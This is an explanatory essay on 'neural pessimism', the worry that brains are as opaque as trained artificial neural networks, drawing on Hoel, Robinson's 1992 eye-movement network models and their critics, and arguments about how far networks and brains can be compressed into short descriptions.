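# Neural pessimism: if trained neural networks are opaque, must the brain be opaque too?

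## What is the worry that brains are as opaque as trained neural networks?

Neural pessimism, which is not an established term, is the view that brains will probably be hard to explain as mechanisms because trained artificial neural networks already are. An artificial neural network is a computer program, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that gets its abilities from training on examples rather than from instructions somebody wrote. Such networks recognise faces, play board games and produce the text of chatbots. Anyone with the file can read every number inside a network, but the people who build them often cannot say how a given network does what it does. The brain has far more parts, and they are harder to observe because they are inside a skull.

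In *Neuroscience is pre-paradigmatic. Consciousness is why*, Erik Hoel (2024) asks why anyone would think the brain is not a black box, when even small artificial networks are black boxes to their makers and the brain is a messier network with more parameters. He calls this the hardest question in neuroscience. Hoel, a writer who trained as a neuroscientist, complains that the field has produced plenty of "cool" results since 2000 but few fundamental ones. If the brain is a black box, he thinks every neuroscience textbook should open with that fact, because it would mean the subject is "closing in on impossibly hard". AI researchers struggle "despite having perfect access" to their networks, and neuroscientists have less access because what they study is "locked behind blood and bone".

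### Fully visible, still not understood

The parts of a network are simple. A unit, the stand-in for a nerve cell, receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total to get its output. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1 and their weights are 0.5, −2 and 0.3, the total is 0.8. A common rule keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit outputs 0.8. If the middle input rises to 1, the total drops to −1.2 and the unit outputs zero. The ancestor of such units dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts.

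A neural network has hidden units, often in many layers, between the units that take in the input (such as the pixels of a photograph) and the units that give the answer. Designers decide how many hidden units there are and how they connect, but training sets the weights. The program runs on some examples, measures how far its answers are from the right ones, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes together, and repeats the cycle many times. A hidden unit ends up with whatever role helped reduce the error. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traces the opacity of these systems to developers' limited influence on how a system solves its problem, since they choose only the architecture, the learning algorithm and the learning environment.

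Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls trained neural networks "fully transparent" mathematically, since a person can look up every weight, even where there are billions, and compute with it. But the person generally cannot say what the numbers mean or how the parts combine to give the output. This is partly because the effect of one weight depends on what happens elsewhere in the network. In the unit above, the third input makes no difference while the second is on. When millions of units feed one another, individual weights are no longer informative on their own.

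Networks also tend to use distributed representations. A pattern over many units carries a piece of information, such as the presence of a dog's ear, and each of those units helps carry other information too. Zednik points out that an explanation may depend far more on knowing these high-level representations than on knowing the weights, and that there is no simple correspondence between the two.

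A system is opaque in this sense if we can inspect every part of it and still not understand how the parts produce its behaviour. Systems other than neural networks can be opaque too. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce "a mountain of computer tape", with no obvious way to find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

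Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, made this point about neuroscience with a thought experiment. They imagined that neuroscientists could record the wiring, activity and plasticity of a whole circuit while an animal behaves. The neuroscientists would still have to get from those records to an understanding of the circuit. Researchers already have this kind of information about artificial networks, along with their entire training history, yet a meaningful understanding of them "still eludes us". Gao and Ganguli took their standard from Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a physical theory when they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. By that standard, a perfect simulation of a brain would not be enough. If running it were the only way to predict what the animal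 does next, they would be reluctant to claim that they understood the animal.

### What there is to understand

Thompson observes in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that whether a network counts as a black box depends on what one wants to know about it. One person may want to know what each cell or unit does, that is, which stimuli make it respond and how its responses affect the cells downstream. Another may want to know the algorithm, meaning the steps by which the whole system turns inputs into outputs, without the details of single units. A third may want to know how the system came to be that way through learning and, in animals, development and evolution.

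In 1982, the influential vision scientist David Marr divided questions about information-processing systems into three levels, using a supermarket cash register as one example. One can ask what the register computes and why (it adds prices, because that is how shops work out a bill), what steps it follows (it adds column by column, carrying the tens), and which gears or circuits carry out those steps. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Creel argues similarly in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a person can know which algorithm a program follows without knowing how its code produces the result.

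Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, judges that most neuroscientists who study circuits want something close to Marr's middle level, which describes the steps of a computation. Her example is a well-known account of how the visual system recognises objects, in which successive regions of the brain "untangle" the image, so that the activity caused by different views of one object gradually separates from the activity caused by other objects. The account doesn't assign a role to any particular cell or make exact numerical predictions, but experimenters can reason with it and use it to design tests.

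Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that the philosopher Boge similarly distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. People can understand a training procedure thoroughly, because people wrote it, without understanding the network it produces.

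Disputes about neural pessimism mostly concern mechanistic understanding. This means knowing which parts do what, and how they interact to produce a behaviour, well enough to predict the effect of changing them. The parts may be single cells, groups of cells, or patterns of activity.

### The argument step by step

Hoel asks his question and leaves the reader to assemble the argument. Written out, it goes like this:

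1. Trained artificial networks are opaque, although researchers have perfect access to them.
2. Brains resemble those networks in the respects that make them opaque.
3. Brains are also larger, and researchers have much poorer access to them.
4. So brains are at least as opaque as trained artificial networks.

The argument depends largely on whether "opaque" means opaque now or opaque in principle. Humphreys defines both. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know, at that time, all the elements that matter for explaining or justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if the person could not know them, given the kind of creature he or she is. In nearly all the testimony about artificial networks, researchers report only that they do not understand them yet. That supports only the conclusion that nobody understands the brain yet, which is true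 and which no neuroscientist denies. To reach "impossibly hard", the argument must start from the premise that networks are opaque in principle, and failure so far is only modest evidence for that. Hoel says that there are "intelligible mathematical reasons" for the difficulty but does not set them out.

Several authors reject the stronger premise. Thompson argues that a theory one group of scientists finds unintelligible may become intelligible later, and that deep networks are already becoming more intelligible as researchers sharpen their questions and tools. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of what individual units in language models represent, goes further. It holds, without having shown it, that people can fully interpret artificial networks if they put in about as much effort as biology has taken. Living cells, too, must have looked hopeless to the first molecular biologists.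 *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) is more guarded about interpretability, the research that tries to explain what trained networks compute. It describes many intriguing findings but little agreement on a framework, and calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", the same word Hoel uses for neuroscience.

The resemblance premise also needs care. The pessimist's argument requires brains and trained networks to share the causes of opacity: connection strengths that come from experience, information spread over many cells, and strongly nonlinear interactions. A different resemblance gets the most attention, which is that networks can predict brain activity. Researchers have long used networks, formerly called connectionist models, to model thought and behaviour, and *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) describes the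 current wave of such work on brain data. Lindsay reviews its best-known success, in which networks that had learned to recognise objects also predicted activity in the visual cortex of primates. But a clear system and an opaque one could both predict the same recordings, so this success doesn't establish the resemblance the argument requires.

Brains do have these features to some degree, and nobody assigned roles to neurons or to hidden units. But it is unclear how far the likeness goes. Gao and Ganguli did not expect that understanding artificial networks would directly explain how the much more complex biological ones work. If they are right, it is not obvious that a failure to understand artificial networks would carry over to brains either. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points to a difference that may make brains easier to understand. Organisms have to save energy and space and build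 themselves out of proteins, and these constraints produce recurring designs that people can learn to recognise.

The third premise is the easiest to accept. Gao and Ganguli estimated in 2015 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once, spike by spike, doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, it would take more than a century before they could record a full mammalian circuit behind a complex behaviour, which has a million to a billion neurons. The brain also keeps changing. Hoel cites a finding that about 7% of synaptic boutons, the points of contact between neurons, turn over every week in the visual cortex of macaques.

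But poor access is different from opacity. Better instruments would fix poor access, though artificial networks show that access is not enough for understanding. As Lindsay writes, recording technology "was never the only bottleneck". Sheer size is also weak evidence of opacity. A glass of water has vastly more molecules than a brain has synapses, yet physicists describe it well with a handful of quantities. So the argument depends mainly on its first two premises. The third makes the brain harder to study but doesn't show that understanding it is hopeless.

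### How much is supposed to follow

"The brain is opaque" can mean at least three things, and writers who use similar language do not all mean the same one.

The weak conclusion is that the brain can't be explained cell by cell. David Robinson, who studied the control of eye movements, drew this conclusion in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992). He called the attempt to explain a real neural network one cell at a time "futile" and suggested that researchers might have to settle for higher levels of organisation. A World Economic Forum article (2020) expresses a similar doubt: if the brain's neurons, like hidden units, are the product of an optimisation process, looking for the function of each one may not be much use. Someone can accept the weak conclusion and still expect a good mechanistic account in terms of populations of cells.

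The middle conclusion is that no usable algorithmic description exists, meaning that nothing much shorter than the full list of connections captures how the system works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) come close to this view, with hedges, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They are fairly hopeful about explaining how the brain learns and develops, and would have neuroscientists study that instead. Lindsay disagrees. She grants that nobody can guarantee a satisfying description of any trained network, but thinks it reasonable to expect some description more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values, for both networks and brains. Her expectation is modest, since a description could be a thousand times shorter than the list and still be too long to use.

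The strong conclusion is that no mechanistic understanding of the brain is possible. Hardly anyone asserts this outright. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, comes nearest, with a mathematical argument about how many experiments such an understanding would take. But the argument covers only "comprehensive" understanding in the worst case and leaves open whether lesser kinds are possible. Hoel's "closing in on impossibly hard" falls somewhere between the middle conclusion and the strong one, because it stops short of impossibility and he does not say which sort of understanding he means.

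### Hoel's own conclusion

Hoel wants neuroscientists to work on consciousness rather than give up, and he offers what he calls a very simple proof that they must. He argues that consciousness is the primary function of the brain and that there is no well-accepted theory of consciousness, so neuroscience is pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, and Hoel uses it for a field that is troubled by an unexplained anomaly and has not yet found its unifying theory. "Nothing in the brain makes sense except in the light of consciousness," he writes, adapting a famous line about evolution and biology.

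Neither premise of that proof is about opacity, and the opacity argument does not lead to the proof's conclusion. An image classifier is hard to understand because of how training sets its weights, and nobody supposes that a theory of consciousness would make it easier to understand. If brains are opaque for the same reason, such a theory would not make them less opaque. It might identify which physical systems have experiences without explaining how a circuit recognises a face. The two arguments even compete a little, since each offers to explain why neuroscience has moved slowly. A reader persuaded by the black-box comparison has less need to explain the slow progress by the lack of a theory of consciousness. Hoel's case for consciousness therefore depends on his claim about what the brain is primarily for, which he admits people could dispute.

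## How did models of eye movement lead to pessimism in 1992?

Robinson's pessimism came from studying one of the best-understood systems in the brain, the one that moves the eyes. He was an electrical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, and *A How-to-Model Guide for Neuroscience* describes him as the generally acknowledged father of quantitative research on eye movement. His field had detailed anatomy, recordings from single cells and mathematical models that approximated how the eyes behave. By the early 1990s, some very small artificial neural networks had helped convince him that neither the recordings nor the models explained how the cells controlled the eyes.

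### Three commands, mixed in every cell

An eye is much easier to control than an arm. The same nerve signal can leave an arm in many positions, because opposing arm muscles can tighten together and the arm may be holding a cup or a suitcase. Opposing eye muscles never tighten together, and their load never changes. Robinson pointed out in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements* (1991) that an equation can therefore link the firing of motoneurons, the cells that drive the muscles, to the position and velocity of the eye.

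The incoming signals are simple too. The semicircular canals of the inner ear sense how fast the head is turning. Their nerve fibres fire about 100 times a second at rest, faster when the head turns one way and slower when it turns the other. Because the rate stays well above zero, it varies almost linearly with head velocity. The cells further along also respond almost linearly, and addition and multiplication describe most of what they do.

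Three systems send commands to the motoneurons. Each command specifies an eye velocity, and all three arrive in the same part of the brainstem. The vestibulo-ocular reflex turns the eyes opposite to the head's movement so that the image on the retina stays still. The saccadic system makes the eyes jump from one target to another, as in reading. Smooth pursuit keeps the eyes on a moving target.

Engineers summarise such systems in block diagrams, with a box for each operation and arrows for the signals. Here the diagram needs only three arrows meeting at the motoneurons. A physiologist who believed it might expect to find reflex cells, saccade cells and pursuit cells nearby. Instead, the cells carry mixtures:

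R = R₀ + rₚEₚ + rᵥEᵥ + rₛEₛ

R is the firing rate of one cell, and R₀ is its high resting rate. The three E's are the eye velocities that pursuit, the reflex and the saccadic system call for, and the three r's are how strongly each velocity affects this cell. The r's vary seemingly at random from cell to cell.

In *Distributed Parallel Processing in the Vestibulo-Oculomotor System*, Anastasio and Robinson (1989) set out to reproduce this diversity with a trained network. Starting from random weights, the network learned to turn the velocity commands into the right motoneuron signals. The hidden units ended up with mixtures that followed the same equation and looked much like those in the brainstem, although training had only required the total to be correct.

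A made-up example with three hidden units shows why that is enough. Let p, v and s be the commands for pursuit, reflex and saccade, and suppose the motoneuron needs their sum, p + v + s. Unit A carries 2p + v − s, unit B carries −p + v + s, and unit C carries −v + s. The motoneuron adds these three signals. The table shows each unit's change from its resting rate when one command is 10 and the others are zero.

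| Active command | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Sum at the motoneuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | +20 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Reflex | +10 | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Saccade | −10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The network just adds three numbers, and unit C's odd responses offset those of A and B. Someone recording only from C would find no change in its firing during pursuit, slower firing during the reflex and faster firing during saccades. They might naturally but wrongly guess that C switches off the reflex when the eyes jump.

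Many other mixtures would work equally well. The three units have nine coefficients, and the task requires only that the p's add up to one, as must the v's and the s's. These three conditions leave six coefficients free. Another training run, starting from different random weights, could give every unit a new profile without changing the eye's movement. So the profile of any one cell depends partly on chance events in its history.

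However, anyone who has all three formulas can explain this network with one line of arithmetic. It seems mysterious only when you look at one unit at a time.

Anastasio and Robinson found the same scatter in directions. The canals and the eye muscles lie in different planes, so the reflex has to convert a rotation of the head into pulls on particular muscles. A theorist can write this conversion as a matrix, a grid of multipliers. On that scheme, an intermediate cell should respond best to rotation about an axis somewhere between that of a canal and that of a muscle. In the trained networks of *Distributed parallel processing in the vertical vestibulo-ocular reflex* (1990), the hidden units' axes pointed in all sorts of directions, as the axes of intermediate cells do in cats. Robinson doubted that it meant anything to ask, as physiologists liked to, which coordinate system such a cell was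 working in.

### The neural integrator

The eye's tissues are elastic, so an eye that has turned to one side needs a steady pull to stay there. Moving it takes an additional pull in proportion to its speed. With the muscle lag of 0.2 seconds that Robinson's group used, the motoneurons must supply:

drive = position + 0.2 × velocity

An eye passing 10 degrees at 100 degrees per second needs a drive of 10 + 20 = 30. Once it has stopped there, it needs 10. But the commands that reach the brainstem specify only velocity. Some cells must keep a running total of these commands, so that a command of 100 degrees per second for a tenth of a second leaves a lasting signal of 10 degrees. The cells that do this, which is integration in the calculus sense, make up the neural integrator.

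The integrator was a major success for block diagrams. According to *Two Electrical Engineers, One Problem, and Evolution Produced the Same Solution*, Robinson had no recordings of such a network and proposed that it must exist based only on his model. Physiologists later found it in the brainstem. The diagrams also helped doctors diagnose eye movement disorders.

The diagram does not show how neurons integrate. It just has a box labelled 1/s, the engineer's symbol for integration, alongside a direct path for velocity. Galiana and Outerbridge had shown that a circuit with no integrator box could give exactly the same output. Their circuit runs the drive through an internal copy of the eye's mechanics, which predicts where the eye will be, and adds the prediction back in. No measurement of inputs and outputs could tell the two circuits apart. Robinson suspected that the choice between them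 was meaningless, because a network he had trained with Donald Arnold used both kinds of pathway.

A physiologist has to explain how neurons with brief responses can hold a signal for much longer. A single neuron in that model loses most of its response to an input within about 5 milliseconds, whereas the real integrator holds its signal with a time constant of about 20 seconds, 4,000 times as long. Positive feedback can make the signal last that long. If a cell gets back a fraction w of its own activity, its activity decays with a time constant of 5 ms ÷ (1 − w). To reach 20 seconds, w must be 0.99975. At 0.99, the time constant is only half a second, which is why early models with a single, finely set feedback loop were so fragile.

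Arnold and Robinson (1991), in *A learning network model of the neural integrator of the oculomotor system*, used training to find the feedback. Their basic network had two inputs from the canals, four interneurons, each connected to itself and to the others, and two motoneurons. The error was retinal slip, the speed at which the image slides across the retina. The program changed each weight slightly to find out how it affected the slip. After about 500 rounds of adjustment, the network could hold an eye position for as long as the brain does.

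Every interneuron in the model carried the complete position signal rather than a partly computed one. Recordings near the real integrator show the same pattern. These cells therefore mislead in a different way from unit C above, because recording from any of them reveals the result of the computation but none of the intermediate steps.

The weights are more helpful. Arnold and Robinson warned that a unit could excite itself through so many pathways that single weights meant little. But they found that in all 20 networks they trained with realistic constraints on the incoming and outgoing connections, interneurons on the same side of the brain excited one another and those on opposite sides inhibited one another.

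The weights they published for one network show the pattern's effect. Interneuron 1 receives feedback with weights of 0.16 and 0.24 from its own side and −0.24 and −0.22 from the other. When the head turns, one side speeds up as the other slows down. If each unit changes by 1, interneuron 1 gets back 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.22 = 0.86, so most of the signal sustains itself. If all four units speed up together, as they would with a shift in the resting rate, the terms nearly cancel, leaving −0.06, and the shift dies away. The network therefore retains the signal from the head's movement but not a change in the resting rate. This is a mechanistic explanation of a trained network, at the level of two groups of cells.

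The network was less robust than the brain. When Arnold and Robinson disabled one unit in a version with 16 interneurons, the time constant fell from 20 seconds to 150 milliseconds. The formula above implies that the feedback had dropped only to about 0.97. An experimenter who saw only that lesion might have concluded that the disabled unit stored the memory, even though the other 15 had been doing much the same work.

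### "A true roadblock"

Robinson observed in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* that engineers who train a network to control a complicated machine don't examine its hidden units, because they would find little they could interpret. Neurophysiologists "spend their careers doing just that", he wrote, and find "bits and scraps of signals". He also argued that knowing a system's function, and having elegant mathematics for it, tells one hardly anything about what its cells will look like. For both reasons, he retreated to higher levels of organisation.

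It is unclear which higher level he had in mind, since his field already used block diagrams and he had spent years warning people about them. *Orienting Gaze Toward a Visual Target* approvingly quotes an earlier warning of his that the diagrams risk suggesting that separate pieces of the nervous system perform the operations in the boxes. Sometimes pieces of the brain match the boxes fairly well. *Box-and-arrow explanations need not be more abstract than neuroscientific mechanism descriptions* describes a model of how the eyes follow a moving scene, in which researchers assigned one box largely to a region of the cerebellum and another to the retina and visual pathways. Even in that model, some parts of the anatomy had no clear place in the diagram.

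Robinson's 1991 paper is more specific about what was missing. To test a model like the integrator network, someone would have to find out how a small set of neighbouring cells exchange and process signals. The technology for that did not exist, and Robinson knew of no successful example. He called this "a true roadblock in neurophysiology". If nobody got past it, the field would forever have to "describe what cell groups do but not how they do it".

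### The replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* prints long articles with short commentaries from other researchers and a response from the author. Robinson's article appeared in a 1992 issue on the control of movement, alongside one by Eberhard Fetz, who recorded from cells that control monkeys' limbs. Fetz also argued that single cells do not neatly encode variables such as force or direction, and several commentators thought he was too pessimistic about recording.

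In his response, *Saving the baby*, Fetz denied being gloomy. He wrote that recordings sample only a few cells from a large system and leave researchers to guess at the rest, and that a trained network can fill the gap. With an animal, "one is only guessing" what a cell's activity is for, but in a network one can follow the unit's connections and demonstrate it. If units and cells behave alike in the same task, the unit's role becomes a hypothesis about the cell's. Fetz and Robinson drew nearly opposite lessons from the same kind of network.

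Fetz also had a better account than Robinson of "rogue" cells, those whose activity seems wrong for the movement. Robinson suggested that cells with appropriate activity outnumber them. Fetz thought that rogue cells might make sense when considered together with other cells, with their inappropriate components cancelling out. This happens in the three-unit example, where unit B works against pursuit and unit A compensates.

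The difficulty is that a network can behave like the brain without working like it. Two other commentators, Kalaska and Crammond, objected that a modeller can pick out the hidden units that happen to resemble neurons, just as a physiologist can pick out the neurons that happen to track a movement. Fetz replied that one should check whether the matching units and cells are typical of their populations. Arnold and Robinson's results suggest that this may not be enough. When they let the weights take either sign, their basic network still integrated well, but its excitation and inhibition were arranged at random, unlike the brain's. In a version that also accounted for the eye muscles, about a quarter of the units carried position and velocity signals in opposite directions, which physiologists had rarely seen in monkeys. Those units disappeared once the modellers imposed connections known from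 anatomy. Tracing a unit's connections explains the network, but whether it also explains the brain depends on how much anatomy the modellers built in.

Such a model could be informative if it was based on enough physiological data. *Computational Analysis Suggests a New Hypothesis for Motor Learning* (1992) used a network to work out where in the brain changes occur when an animal learns to adjust its vestibulo-ocular reflex, which was then in dispute. Given what experimenters knew about the reflex, the changes had to occur in both the cerebellum and the brainstem.

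Fuchs and colleagues, who also studied eye movements, defended single-cell work and saw little value in network models. According to Fetz, their commentary argued that paradoxical responses become easy to interpret once the system is better understood, and that cells several connections away from the motoneurons still show a robust relation to eye movement. Fetz agreed with the first claim but said that reaching that understanding required simulations. He answered the second by saying that one can always find tidy cells by ignoring the untidy ones. His argument is stronger, because the mixtures were in the recordings before anyone trained a network to reproduce them.

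The mathematician Ichiro Tsuda thought that Robinson had given up on single cells too soon. Tsuda (1992), in *Nonlinear dynamical systems theory and engineering neural network*, argued that the timing of a cell's activity carries information that its average firing rate leaves out. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to lines of any orientation at first and become selective a moment later. Others change their preferred orientation over time. Signals that are mixed together in the average might therefore be separable by when they occur. Tsuda conceded that one cell could carry only limited information this way, and that a complete code would need the whole network.

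Tsuda recommended describing the network with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes from moment to moment. He cited Walter Freeman's work on smell in rabbits, in which the pattern of activity across the olfactory bulb carries information about the odour and only the collective activity is meaningful. Such a theory describes a process and not just its inputs and outputs, so it could help explain the "how" that Robinson had despaired of. Tsuda considered "what" the harder question, because nobody specifies the purpose of a group of neurons in advance, as an engineer does for a computer. Robinson could focus on "how" because the "what" was already clear in the system he studied.

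Robinson (1992), in *How far into brain function can neural networks take us?*, answered the commentators in the same issue. The debate extended beyond eye movements. The physicist Amit (1992), in *In defence of single-electrode recordings*, described neuroscience as split between people who thought the cortex too complex for single electrodes and people who kept discovering single neurons that recognised senior laboratory staff. The psychologist Michael McCloskey had meanwhile questioned whether connectionist models of the mind count as theories.

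### How much depended on the tools of the time

Robinson allowed that the roadblock could be temporary. He wrote that the technology was "not yet available", and his "forever" was conditional on nobody solving the problem. He and Arnold soon began to get round it. Their model implied that integration depends on inhibition between the two sides of the brainstem. In *The oculomotor integrator*, Arnold and Robinson (1997) tested this in rhesus monkeys by electrically stimulating the midline, where the connecting fibres cross. The integrator became leaky, meaning that it could no longer hold eye position steady, and it recovered afterwards. Cutting the connection with a lesion at the same spot disabled it permanently. They could test the mechanism this way without knowing the role of each cell. In a 2011 talk, *Bridging single-neuron measurements and network function*, Goldman presented models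 as the way to connect recordings, anatomy and lesion studies, with the goldfish eye-movement system as an example. Researchers have since mapped the wiring of the integrator in larval zebrafish.

His point about single cells did not depend on the quality of the tools. Even with a perfect electrode in unit C, the experimenter would record −v + s and be just as misled. Likewise, better measurements of eye movements could not distinguish the two block diagrams, because their outputs are identical. These remain good reasons to accept the weak form of neural pessimism, on which cell-by-cell explanation fails, but they give no reason to expect explanation in terms of groups of cells to fail too. The integrator network is a case where that kind of explanation succeeds.

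Robinson extrapolated the rest of his case from networks that he and his colleagues had largely understood. He granted that the eye-movement system was simple enough to work out how its cells relate to its behaviour. But he feared that in a more complicated system, single cells would give little information about what the system was meant to do, "never mind how". This was a conjecture in 1992, because he had no complicated network to use as an example.

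Later work on complicated behaviour suggests that Robinson may have been too pessimistic. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025) deals with mixed responses in the prefrontal cortex, far from any muscle, in monkeys that had to attend to one feature of a stimulus and ignore another depending on the context. The method looks for a small circuit of interacting task variables that could produce the many different single-cell responses. It found that the brain suppresses the irrelevant information, which earlier methods based on correlations had missed in the same data. The circuit is inferred from activity, and nobody has traced it in the monkeys' wiring. But it is inferred from the kind of recordings that Robinson thought yielded only "arcane hints", taken from many cells and analysed together.

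## Can a trained network or a brain be described briefly enough to understand?

Robinson's eye-movement networks had simple jobs, and a few lines of algebra explain them. Lillicrap and Kording cite the reflex he studied as an example of a domain where the world is simple and people can build good models. They doubt that anyone can do the same for a brain that recognises thousands of objects. Their reason, which Robinson did not have, is that such a brain has to contain a great many facts, and there may be no short way to state them.

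In Lillicrap and Kording's experience, people have so far had a meaningful understanding only of things they could describe compactly. The code for an image-recognition network meets this standard. It takes fewer than 100 lines, and someone who has learned it can adapt it to other problems. Training then fills the network with millions of weights, and nobody can explain briefly how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding test for explanations of the weights. A useful one would let a programmer write a strong Go player or image classifier directly, with no training.

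Lillicrap and Kording use two games to explain compressibility, the extent to which a much shorter description can capture what a system does. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go that well. Go has about 10^1600 reasonably probable games, assuming about 100 options at each of 800 moves, and advice that ruled out half of them would still leave 5 × 10^1599. They think good play in Go depends on a very long list of rules, so that however many a player has learned, the rest still matter a lot.

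The number of possible games is a poor guide to whether good play can be described briefly. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 1,000, and whoever takes the last match wins. They can play more than 10^260 different games, yet the second player can always win by leaving a multiple of four after each turn. People have long tried to distil Go into books and have largely failed, which is better evidence that good play in Go is hard to describe briefly.

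Lillicrap and Kording then explain why the weights of a capable network should be hard to describe briefly. The weights store information about the world, much of which is arbitrary. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that the ones in a famous song are red. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and may know megabytes of information about each. Since experience also changes the brain's connections, the same argument should apply to brains. An adult's connections may be "prohibitively hard" to understand, even if the rules that formed them are not.

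This also gives them an answer to the glass of water example. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the state of every molecule because the molecules are identical and quickly lose any trace of their past. A neuron may be unlike any other, and its connections may reflect events going back to the animal's birth. That is a good reason to doubt that averages over all the cells will be enough, but it does not rule out more selective groupings. The cells in Arnold and Robinson's integrator had individual weights shaped by training, yet grouping them by side of the brain still explained how they held the eye in place.

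### How far networks can shrink

In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording reported that researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard test of photograph recognition, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Even after compression, people could not understand the networks.

Researchers have since compressed some networks a great deal. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the weights of a large one. They gave every unit in the large network a label of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so its wiring rules have to work for many pairs. For handwritten digits, a small network with about 2,000 parameters generated a large one with about 600,000. Without further training, the large network got 94% of new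 digits right, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. For small colour photographs in ten categories, 92-fold compression reduced 1.4 million weights to the equivalent of about 15,000, and accuracy fell from 89% to 76%. The method also worked on ImageNet.

These results show that some compressible networks perform well. They don't show that an ordinary trained network is equally compressible, because Shuvaev and colleagues alternated between training the large network and compressing it with the small one, which pushed it towards solutions that compress well. Compression also changed what the weights looked like. Those of an uncompressed digit-recognition network resembled templates for particular digits, while those of the compressed one resembled the striped patches that many cells in the visual cortex respond to. The compressed network may therefore be easier to interpret, but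 its short description is still a trained neural network with 2,000 parameters.

Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) estimated how much structure training puts into ordinary weights. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, they approximated the length of the shortest program that could print a network's weights, since no method can compute this length exactly for every object. The estimate fell as networks learned and rose when they overfitted, that is, began to fit accidents of their training examples. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) gives similar evidence for networks whose weights can take only two values. So training replaces some of the initial randomness with order. But Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also found that the complexity grew with the amount of training data, as one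 would expect if the weights were accumulating facts.

How much a network can be compressed depends on how it solves its task as well as on the task itself. Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, points out that two networks can have equally low training error even if one has memorised the examples, using a large fraction of its weights, and the other has found a general solution that needs only a few weights.

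*Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) suggests that compressibility can't serve as a measure of understanding, because a network with a shorter description isn't always better understood. The study compared networks that learned steadily with networks that "grokked", meaning they memorised their examples first and got new ones right only much later. On one task, a kind of clock arithmetic, both sorts of network learned to represent numbers as combinations of waves, so someone who discovered those waves would have much the same insight into both. Yet some of the steady learners were significantly more compressible, as measured by how many small weights the researchers could prune.

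### The genome and the synapses

Lillicrap and Kording are more hopeful about biology's counterpart to the 100 lines of code. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, and each takes two bits to encode because it has four possible values. The genome's contribution to the brain therefore fits in 6 × 10^9 bits, less than a gigabyte. The real figure should be much lower, because DNA is highly redundant and most of it does not code for proteins.

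Synapses can hold far more. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) measured 288 dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, in a rat's hippocampus. The size of a spine's head tracks the strength of its synapse. When one nerve fibre formed two synapses on the same dendrite, the two shared a history, so the difference in size between their spines showed how precisely the brain sets spine size. At that precision there were 24 distinguishable sizes, which can carry at most log₂ 24 = 4.59 bits, or 4.1 bits after accounting for how often each size occurred. The precision estimate comes from only ten such pairs. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower estimate, 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammals.

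Listing which neurons connect takes even more information than listing the strengths. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that picking one target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, and the human brain has about 10^14 connections. The table applies these figures to the whole human brain. It also includes people's knowledge of objects, assuming one megabyte for each of the 30,000 categories.

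| Quantity | Bits | Multiple of the genome's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the genome | 6 × 10^9 | 1 |
| Facts about 30,000 categories | 2.4 × 10^11 | 40 |
| Synaptic strengths, lower estimate | 1.9–3.4 × 10^14 | 32,000–57,000 |
| Synaptic strengths, higher estimate | 4.1–4.6 × 10^14 | 68,000–77,000 |
| Targets of all connections | 3.7 × 10^15 | about 620,000 |

The genome can't list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them. But the gap between the genome's information and the synapses' capacity isn't all learned knowledge. Capacity is only what the synapses could store, and chance events during development may account for much of what is there. A lifetime may also be too short to fill them. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) assumes that the senses supply new information at a hundredth of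 the rate they can carry. At that rate, learning 4 × 10^14 bits would take 133 years. The facts about objects are more relevant to Lillicrap and Kording's argument. Even at one megabyte per category, which is a guess, they would contain 40 times as much information as the entire genome.

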